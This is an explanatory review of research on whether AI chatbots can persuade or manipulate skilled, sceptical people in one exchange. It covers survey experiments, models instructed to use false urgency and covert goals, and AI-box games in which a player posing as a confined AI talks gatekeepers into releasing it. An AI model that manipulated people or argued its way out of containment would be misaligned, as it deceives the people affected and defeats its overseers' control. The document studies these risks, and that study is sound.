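# Can language models manipulate experienced people in a single exchange? The evidence on AI persuasion of skilled and sceptical audiences

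## What the question means and how persuasion is measured

Language models are the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tested how far those replies can change what people believe or do, mostly by paying members of the public to discuss politics with a model for a few minutes. Participants' opinions usually shift. It is less clear what happens when the person is experienced and does not want to be persuaded, like a doctor reading about a drug or a fraud investigator reading a payment request. Such people have more knowledge to argue back with than most survey participants. They may also be overconfident, and a single message or conversation leaves little time to discover that.

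Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially worse than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. One reason is that the word "persuasion" covers very different things.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a chatbot whether to change suppliers. It replies that the rival supplier had a defect rate of 0.4% last year, against 1.1% for the current one, and links to the audit containing both figures. The manager can check the figures and still keep the current supplier because delivery times matter more. Later in the conversation, the chatbot falsely adds that the offer closes within the hour and that the manager's colleagues have already agreed to it. These claims work only if the manager doesn't check them.

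Offering the audit is rational persuasion, and inventing the deadline is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, which leaves people able to deliberate. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Its list of manipulative cues includes false urgency, pressure to conform, and appeals to guilt and fear. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) classes deception, which works by creating false beliefs, as one type of manipulation.

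Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen use it for manipulation as well, partly because a model told to change someone's mind will probably mix the two. Experiments usually use this wider sense, in which persuasion is any change of belief, attitude or action through communication, and manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

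Manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion. Some philosophers define it as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are rarely hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) claims only that manipulation often operates covertly. True statements are also hard to classify. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose it when they hear the survival rate. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line when a persuader selects only the facts that help the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction contentious in practice.

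A change of opinion does not show what kind of influence produced it. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulative cues and changes of opinion separately, with 10,101 participants and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, either with or without instructions to use manipulative cues, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue with the instructions and 8.8% without them. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance task, however, the instructions made people more likely to harden a view they already held. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest reasons may have caused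 some or all of the change.

Skill at one kind of influence also doesn't imply skill at the other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared fifteen models on nine automated persuasion tests. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1, which won two, came last on another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. Rankings on the tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another and mostly followed the models' general ability. Rankings on the tests of manipulation agreed neither with those nor with one another. Refusals explain some of this, since capable models often decline manipulative tasks and then score zero. All the tests used other programs as the audience, so the result is more about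 the tests than about people.

### What counts as a single exchange

A single exchange can be one written message or one conversation in one sitting, and the conversation is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.94 points further on a 0 to 100 scale than a 200-word message by the same model, an effect 41% larger. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. This is probably because a conversation lets the model answer the objection a person actually has. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

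Sustained influence takes place over many conversations across days, weeks or months, and there are reasons to expect it to work differently than in a single exchange. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that people in survey experiments talk with an unfamiliar chatbot. The one they use at home is familiar and may draw on past conversations, which could make them trust it more. It can also return to a subject repeatedly. But few users raise any particular political topic, so a chatbot may have few natural opportunities to influence their views on it.

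### Three kinds of experience

An audience can know the subject, be practised in argument, or know how persuasion works. A person may have one of these strengths without the others, and each would help with a different part of the purchasing conversation. Someone who has bought components for twenty years might recognise that a 0.4% defect rate is implausible. A competitive debater with no knowledge of components might notice that a lower defect rate does not by itself justify the cost of switching. A fraud investigator with neither background might still distrust the one-hour deadline.

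Skill at persuading others is different from resistance to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers at persuading members of the public. A debater's loss to the AI in that contest doesn't show that the AI could change her own mind.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure experience. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, uses participants' ratings of their own expertise. Such ratings are easy to collect but may reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

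### How a study measures an effect

In the usual design, participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a conversation with a model that tries to persuade them or to a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in knowledge, stubbornness and everything else. If the groups' final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

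For example, both groups might start with an average rating of 40 for the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". After the conversations, the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 43. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 3 without any persuasion, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it, so the effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points (pp). To compare this with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread. If the SD is 30 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3 SD.

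*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) illustrates why a study that reports only the 12-point rise can mislead. The model in its experiments argued against each person's starting position unless that position was near the middle. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody persuades them, and this drift looks the same as movement towards the model's side. The paper therefore warns against treating its raw before-to-after changes as clean estimates of persuasion.

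What an effect size means depends on the control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an active control, in which people chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also used one, with topics such as recycling and antibiotics. This removes any effect of simply talking to an AI. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read one-sided arguments on cards, so the comparison measures how much the AI adds to material that is already persuasive. An effect of the same size would therefore be more impressive in that study than in one with a neutral chat as the control.

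Units also cause confusion. Velez and colleagues report the result of one open conversation about a universal basic income as 0.36 SD, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale (about an eighth of its length), and as 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. The vote figure is larger because the researchers counted only expressed support as a yes, so moving one step from neutral to mild support was enough to add a yes vote. Percentage points here measure the change in the share of people voting yes, whereas in the car example they measure distance along a scale.

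An average also doesn't show how the shift was distributed. An average of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that one person in ten moved ninety and the rest didn't move. To learn anything about experienced people, a study has to estimate their shift separately and show that it differs from other people's by more than chance. It should also account for where they started, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move only five points closer to full agreement.

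### Why experience might protect

Starting points matter for another reason, which Bayes' rule makes exact. The rule says how a probability should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A message with a ratio of 3 should triple a reader's odds that the claim is true.

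| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 pp |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 pp |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | about 3% | about 2 pp |

A newcomer with no view moves by 25 points. An expert with good grounds for starting at 1% moves by two, although both gave the message the same weight. On a rating scale the expert would look closed to argument when she has done nothing of the kind. Her protection comes entirely from her starting belief, so it would shield a mistaken belief equally well. (The arithmetic suits factual claims. Support for a policy is not a probability, though the beliefs behind it often are.)

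Experience could also lower the likelihood ratio itself. If a persuader could make an equally convincing case whether or not the claim was true, a convincing case is no evidence for the claim, and the ratio is close to 1. Recognising this takes some understanding of what persuaders do. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people gradually learn the goals and tactics of those who try to influence them and use that knowledge to cope. Isaac and Calder (2025) review the consumer research that followed in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*. The theory predicts that recognising an intent to persuade creates resistance, which experiments test for AI by warning the audience about it. However, according to *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani concluded in 2000 that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how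 readily those motives come to mind and on their mental capacity at the time.

Counterarguing means producing objections, aloud or in thought, while reading or listening. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) gives the example of an opponent of fracking who reads that natural gas is cleaner than coal. She may counterargue that gas is not a clean source either, so the benefit is only relative, or she may bolster her view by recalling that fracking can contaminate drinking water. Subject knowledge provides material for both, and practice in argument should make the objections come faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which should give an expert more errors to catch.

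Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from 1986, describes two routes by which people change their attitudes. On the central route they think through the arguments. On the peripheral route they respond to surface cues, among which Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists a speaker's apparent expertise and the number of arguments. Which route a person takes depends on motivation and ability, as Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains. Experts on a subject have the ability to think through the arguments and often the motivation. So do people high in need for cognition, a measured disposition to engage in effortful thinking, which *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory* links to greater resistance. The model still predicts that strong arguments will persuade careful thinkers, though weak ones will not.

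Some early evidence suggests that experience protects people against persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes research suggesting that advertising can sway inexperienced consumers and leave experienced ones unmoved. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants who rated their own expertise higher changed their decisions less after reading an AI's argument, though this analysis was exploratory.

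### Why it might not

Confidence is one weak point. Blankenship and colleagues gave 241 students a message that opposed their view on drug tests for welfare recipients and asked them to write down their thoughts. A computer then pretended to analyse those thoughts and gave everyone 9 out of 10. Some students were led to believe that this score meant they had refuted the message very well. Within that group, those who believed they had faced the strongest arguments were more certain of their view than those who believed they had faced the weakest (7.0 against 6.1 on a nine-point scale), although all had read the same message. If feeling that they have won can make people more certain, those who are used to winning arguments may stop checking too early.

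Someone skilled in argument can also find reasons for a wrong idea that a persuader has just suggested, and will then regard the idea as her own. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that change through careful thought tend to last longer and resist later correction. An experienced person might therefore be difficult to correct if she is misled, even if misleading her is harder in the first place.

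Expertise is also narrow. A cardiologist reading about immigration statistics is a layperson, but may feel as confident as when reading about cardiology. *Annie, Are You Okay?* similarly points out that a person who distrusts AI in general may still lack the knowledge to resist a particular recommendation. It also cites research on deceptive persuasion in which people noticed that the evidence was questionable but were still influenced by the argument around it.

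Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices monitor automated systems too little, and are more likely to do so when the systems are highly reliable. Monitoring a system differs from weighing an argument, so this finding may not apply to persuasion. If it does, the professionals most at risk would be those whose assistant has been right for months.

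Even someone who reasons perfectly can be swayed by selective information. Cheng and You build their tests of language models on Bayesian persuasion, a piece of game theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. For example, an inspector might know that 30 of every 100 batches are sound and approve a batch only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The seller designs a test that all 30 sound batches pass, along with 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A pass then means a 50% chance that the batch is sound, so the inspector approves 60 batches, half of them faulty. Without the test she would have approved none. She knows how the test works, applies Bayes' rule correctly and never hears a false statement, but the seller has chosen what she finds out. The model assumes that the seller publicly commits to the test beforehand, which a chatbot in conversation does not do, so the example shows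 what selective information can do in principle and does not estimate what chatbots achieve.

Limiting the contact to a single exchange can both hinder and help persuasion. A stranger has had no time to earn trust, and an experienced person may be most guarded at a first meeting. But she has also had no time to look anything up or ask a colleague. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 fact-checkable claims, true or false, per conversation. Persuasive conversations in their experiments lasted nine minutes on average. That leaves a person about twenty seconds per claim, including time to read and reply. She can reject from memory whatever she knows to be wrong, but she has to take the rest on trust or put off deciding. A voter can usually wait, but someone facing a payment request with a deadline may feel that she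 has to decide immediately.

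## Games in which a person plays an AI asking to be released

The oldest test of whether one conversation can persuade a person determined to refuse dates from 2002, when no program could argue well enough to take part. It grew out of a proposal to make a dangerous AI harmless by keeping it on sealed hardware and letting it exchange only text with the people in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thought an AI much cleverer than its guards would talk them into releasing it. People told him they could always say no and couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself while they tried to refuse.

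If an ordinary person playing the AI can talk their way out, a far more intelligent machine presumably can too. But a person's failure doesn't show that a machine would fail, since the person may just not be persuasive enough.

### The rules

In the AI-box game, two people meet in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays a confined AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release it and fully intends to refuse. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The only real stake is the money the AI player pays a gatekeeper who holds out, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

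Gatekeepers have to keep talking until the time is up, but they can resist however they like, including by dropping out of character or flatly rejecting every argument. This makes the game look impossible for them to lose. Some of the rules help the AI player, though. A gatekeeper can't consult real friends, and if she asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. She therefore loses the time and second opinion that an experienced person would normally rely on when a stranger makes a pitch.

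Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from studying one gatekeeper's defeat and concluding that they would have done better. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how firm the gatekeeper was beforehand or what changed. A reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, which would have recorded the gatekeeper's initial position, much as the first rating does in a survey experiment. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

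### The record

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002. He then accepted only opponents who wanted to confine advanced AI in this way and said they couldn't imagine giving in. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He thought these opponents were curious rather than convinced that they wouldn't give in. He won the first of the three games and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

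The gatekeeper who lost the first of those high-stakes games later wrote on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside reason to win. Although he had released the AI, he still favoured confining AI where it makes sense, which was the view Yudkowsky had set out to refute.

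A player called Tuxedage first played the game in 2013 and lost as the AI. Tuxedage then reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI against someone called SoundLogic. The second game had stricter rules: the gatekeeper could not type one-letter replies or browse other websites. Another forum member read the logs and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. When readers asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic said no "after a fair bit of thought".

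Two more gatekeepers then paid to play, and both held out. One, Alexei, had put his chance of losing at 2%, and the other, who stayed anonymous, at less than 1%. According to Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, the games ran to about 13,000 words over two and a half hours and 17,000 words over five hours. Alexei had also negotiated a rule that let him decide what was true in the imagined world, which made it harder for the AI player to win. Even so, the two gatekeepers afterwards put Tuxedage's chance of beating an average person at 80% and 90%. Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, which may include the win as gatekeeper.

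The anonymous gatekeeper's account is the most relevant to the question of experience. This player thought there was a large chance they would have given in if they had not first read Tuxedage's earlier posts about how to play. That fits Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion knowledge. The gatekeeper also thought that the skills needed to win had little to do with most forms of intelligence, and that people who play to prove nobody can outsmart them misunderstand what the game tests.

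Most logs remain secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the logs of a game that the AI player won, except for a stretch that the two players reconstructed from memory. The gatekeeper, an acquaintance of pinkgothic, had put the chance of losing at 0%. One reader who had not believed the secret games were real accepted that this one seemed to be. Another wrote that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did, much as Yudkowsky had predicted people would respond.

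The most detailed recent account by a losing gatekeeper is Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). Datawitch, a software engineer, already believed that a superintelligent AI could escape, but thought it impossible to lose to another person. Datawitch and the opponent, a housemate called Ra, typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, twice the minimum, with no money at stake. By the end Datawitch was exhausted and gave in. Datawitch concluded that "my mind is less defensible than I thought".

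People who played the AI have also written up defeats, including *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. The gatekeeper in the second game found it too uninteresting to contribute a summary.

### How much a win proves

Some people said that nobody could ever talk them round, but one genuine counterexample refutes that claim, and the games probably supply several. Some sceptics suspect that gatekeepers pretended to lose to make people worry about AI. Yudkowsky was willing to play for large sums and then report two defeats, which counts against that suspicion, as do the logs that outsiders have read. So it is reasonable to believe that a committed and informed person can give in to text alone in one sitting.

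*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half. Its author finds that hard to reconcile with how the world looks, since a few hours seems very little time to wear down a commitment. Selective reporting could produce such a figure. Suppose the AI player wins one game in ten. Sixty games then yield 6 wins and 54 defeats, and if players report every win but only one defeat in nine, readers see six of each. A commenter on Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper and never reported it, raised the possibility of selective reporting.

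Researchers have nevertheless relied on the games. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) describes Yudkowsky's result as replicated by others and infers that, past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with people. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), describes him as "often" convincing gatekeepers, but he won only three of five games. Those games were not a random sample, and even if they had been, his true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

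The stakes are also low. A gatekeeper knows that no AI will go free, whereas a prison guard who lets someone out faces real consequences. One commenter argued that prisoners almost always fail to talk their guards into releasing them. Datawitch replied that the game is easier for the gatekeeper in other ways, because it lasts hours rather than a career and the opponent is only human. Another reader offered to play as gatekeeper, risking $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, the AI player would profit on average if their chance of winning were above one in eleven, or about 9%.

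A low success rate might still matter to someone guarding a dangerous system. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But this is no reason to expect a particular experienced person to yield in a particular conversation.

The games also don't separate persuasion by reasons from manipulation. The rules permit both, and outsiders can't tell which one worked because the conversations are kept secret. Tuxedage admits to devising some tactics so manipulative that even Tuxedage found them disgusting, so honest argument is unlikely to explain all the results.

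### A version with one sentence

Yudkowsky later proposed a harder game, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment by typing two words and has told friends that she will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare a single sentence and send it in the first instant. Yudkowsky had never played this version, but thought he had a decent chance against someone who believed they could contain a superhuman AI, if the stakes were large enough to make him play again.

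A commenter replied that the chat system's limit was about the length of four tweets, which might be too short for superhuman intelligence to help enough. The commenter argued that some length must be too short, because even the most convincing single character of text won't convince anyone of much.

This is right for a one-character message. A keyboard offers roughly a hundred characters, so a gatekeeper could check before the game that none of them would persuade her. Even the cleverest opponent could only choose from the same hundred. But each added character multiplies the number of possible messages by a hundred. Four tweets held 560 characters at the time, which allows 100⁵⁶⁰, or 10¹¹²⁰, messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to inspect in advance. The argument therefore establishes that very short messages are safe, but not how long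 a message can be before it stops being safe.

How well the one-sentence limit works also depends on what the sentence has to achieve. Another commenter pointed out that novelists write opening sentences that make people read on. The AI player's sentence only has to make the gatekeeper hesitate, because an ordinary conversation can then begin. The commenter who had proposed the limit admitted that a gatekeeper would most likely lose out of curiosity. A stranger's email to an employee can work in the same way if all it needs is a reply.

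An AI player limited to one message is at a disadvantage because they can't ask what the gatekeeper's objections are. Suppose a gatekeeper has one decisive objection, the AI player knows only that it is one of ten equally likely ones, and answering any of them takes 90 words. A 90-word message then has at best a one in ten chance of addressing the right objection, and covering all ten would take 900 words. In conversation, the AI player can ask which objection it is and then answer it in 90 words. A shrewd player who knows the gatekeeper may guess the objection, which partly offsets the disadvantage. So a gatekeeper who lost after two hours might well have withstood any single message, and one who ignored a message might still lose a long conversation.

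Among survey participants, conversations are only moderately more persuasive than single messages. The gap may be wider for people who have decided to refuse, because a general argument is less likely to address their particular reasons.

### A month against a crowd

In 2025 Yudkowsky suggested a test for superhuman persuasion. Someone would open a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome, and promise to settle it as "no" unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as "yes". The newsletter writer for Manifold, a play-money prediction site, tried this with the site's users in place of the AI, to get a human benchmark. He promised to try very hard to settle the market as "no", and would have put the chance that he would settle it that way at about 80%.

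A couple of hundred traders joined, and those who had bet on "no" argued against those who had bet on "yes". The writer turned down play money and refused to give in to threats of bad ratings. After a month he settled the market as "yes".

By then traders had pledged about $4,000 to charity, which they later paid. The writer estimated that about half of this money might have gone to charity anyway. He was also influenced by reading hundreds of comments, feeling guilty about disappointing people, and meeting the most persistent trader, who had a side bet with his own son on the outcome. He gave this trader most of the credit.

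Commenters objected that the donations were the only serious inducement, and that a result anyone could buy for $4,000 showed only what his price was. He answered that everyone has some threshold. During the month he had conceded that $10,000 in new donations would certainly be enough. He eventually accepted less than half of that, so the appeals may have helped persuade him. But he never called $10,000 his minimum, and people often settle for less than their first figure. A pledge also works differently from an argument, because it changes the consequences of a choice rather than what a person believes about it.

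The AI-box rules exclude real-world payments for this reason. A repeat of the market experiment could ban pledges or require equal ones on both sides. It would still test a crowd's influence over a month of comments, meetings and guilt, which is poor evidence of what one conversation can do.

### A language model in the AI's role

No published game seems to have a current language model play the confined AI against a human gatekeeper determined to refuse. In one set of online transcripts that comes close, the instructions cast Anthropic's model Claude as both a confined superintelligence called Alex and the person talking with Alex, so the transcripts appear to record one program persuading another.

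The nearest case with a human audience comes from a chatbot conversation rather than a game. In early 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years wrote on LessWrong that he had fallen in love with a chatbot character while talking with it over several days. He understood how such programs work and had looked down on people who mistook them for persons. He thought that if the character had been a true general AI, he might have been helpless to resist releasing it. However, he had no means of releasing anything and had not promised to resist.

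In 2002 a human had to stand in for the AI because people were the best persuaders available. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI now persuades people better than expert humans do in conversation, so losses by people playing the AI no longer set an upper limit on what a machine could achieve. A game with a current model could test whether that advantage holds against someone who has decided in advance to say no.

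## Single written messages, in surveys and on a debating forum

Much persuasive writing, such as a campaign email or a social media post, has to work in a single attempt, without the writer hearing the reader's objections. The one-sentence version of the AI-box game has the same handicap. Researchers have used surveys to measure how much such messages persuade the general public. The best-known test on people who are used to arguing took place secretly on an internet forum.

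### What one message does to survey participants

The largest comparison of models at this task is *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 24 language models each write three messages of 150 to 250 words on each of ten US policy issues, in areas such as immigration and healthcare, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024 they randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy.

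A message from a model of average size moved people 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. But those writers were researchers, so the result doesn't show that the models could match professional campaigners.

Larger models did better, though each further gain in persuasiveness took a much bigger increase in size. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training. The smallest model had 70 million. The developers of the two most advanced, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, have not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for each. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a model ten times as large should gain

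1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters increases persuasiveness by 2.9 points, and so does going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. This may overstate the gains for the largest models, because a curve that levels off sooner fitted the data slightly better. That curve predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

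Larger models may be more persuasive because smaller ones sometimes fail to write a proper argument at all. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect on average, while the most advanced models already had full marks. In the study's preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that model size no longer made a significant difference after they adjusted for this score. Length, emotional language and moral language did not predict persuasiveness. The analysis was exploratory and cannot prove what caused the difference. If this explanation is right, there is little left to gain once a model can consistently write a proper argument.

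All 24 models are now old, and the study's forecast covers only the effect of making models larger, but developers also change how they train them. In their later experiments on conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that they assumed were the same size. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, more than twice the 1.59 points they would expect from a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Nobody had tuned the 24 models to persuade, as Bocconi University points out in its account of the study. On the other hand, a single message by GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, moved British participants by 6.9 points, not far above the 2024 average. This comparison is rough because the country and the issues were different. Velez and colleagues found their effect of 0.36 SD with much newer models, DeepSeek V3.2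 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they tested conversations, not single messages.

The study did not single out participants who knew a subject well, so its closest evidence on experience is how the effect varied between issues. The standard deviation was 2.32 points, which means the effect should lie between about 3.5 and 8 points on roughly two thirds of issues. It was relatively small for affirmative action and much larger for veterans' healthcare. Hackenburg and colleagues expected such variation because people are easier to persuade on issues that get less attention. Someone who has heard the usual arguments about affirmative action for years will find little new in 200 words. The same would be true of an expert reading about her own subject, though the study compared issues rather than people, and the issues differ in other ways as well.

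### Whether a conversation adds anything

The later experiments, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, involved nearly 77,000 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average. GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 10.5 points after a conversation, compared with the 6.9 points after a message.

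People who started out disagreeing with the model shifted more than the average participant. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average shift was 9.4 points, compared with 15.2 among those who had disagreed. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who disagreed. This is partly because people who disagreed had more room to move. They had also expressed their disagreement only by choosing a number, on an issue the researchers picked. People who have defended a position in public, or who work on the subject, may be harder to persuade.

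Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a different answer. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. The model always argued against the participant's own view, in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's characteristics and beliefs
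- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it gave no arguments and drew out the participant's own reasons for changing

These moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, except that the interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Arguing with people in conversation worked no better than sending them a generic message. The interview was often the least effective, although the researchers had expected it to work best.

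The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a conversation always added the same number of points, they should have noticed the 3 to 4 points that it added in Britain. But the gain may be proportional to the effect of the message, and in Britain it was 41% to 52%. Their own messages moved people by about 3 points, so a proportional gain would be

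3 × 0.41 ≈ 1.2 points to 3 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6 points.

A gain of that size is at the edge of what their experiments could detect.

They also held the arguments nearly constant, to isolate the effect of engaging with an argument from the effect of the argument itself. When they had a model reduce each text to a one-sentence summary, the summaries for the messages and the conversations largely overlapped. The British conversations had no such restriction and could bring in new material at every turn, and the amount of information a model delivers matters a great deal. The interview supplied no information and had a weak effect, which fits this explanation. So does the length of the American exchanges, which took a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine in Britain. The choice of issues may also have contributed. Many Americans have firm views on immigration and the politics of the classroom,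 while a list of 707 issues must include many that people have hardly considered.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 earlier studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 SD in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Single messages did not differ significantly from conversations when the researchers looked at format alone, but were 0.49 SD worse when they also adjusted for the model and the subject area.

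Each estimate behind that figure is the gap between an AI and a human working in the same format. The figure therefore suggests that AI does better relative to humans in conversation than in writing, which could be true even if conversation made no difference to how far the AI moved anyone. The adjustment also estimates six quantities from only 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its messages were about health while its conversations were about politics. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the calculation relies mainly on messages by the much older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to estimate the difference between health and politics.

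The British experiments are better evidence because they randomly assigned people to a message or a conversation with the same model, and had enough participants to measure the difference precisely. A conversation probably has about a 50% larger effect than a message when the model can bring in new arguments, but going back and forth over the same arguments probably adds little.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

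Unlike survey participants, who are paid to read what they are given, members of r/ChangeMyView argue because they enjoy it. In this section of the discussion site Reddit, which has nearly four million users, someone posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards the reply's author a "delta". *Winning Arguments* (2016) recommended the forum to researchers because it shows people's reasoning as well as the outcome, and reported an average of 54 replies per discussion.

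Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. They describe the method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that does not name them. A program first skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- *Generic*: the models saw only the post.
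- *Personalised*: they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned*: a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had earned awards.

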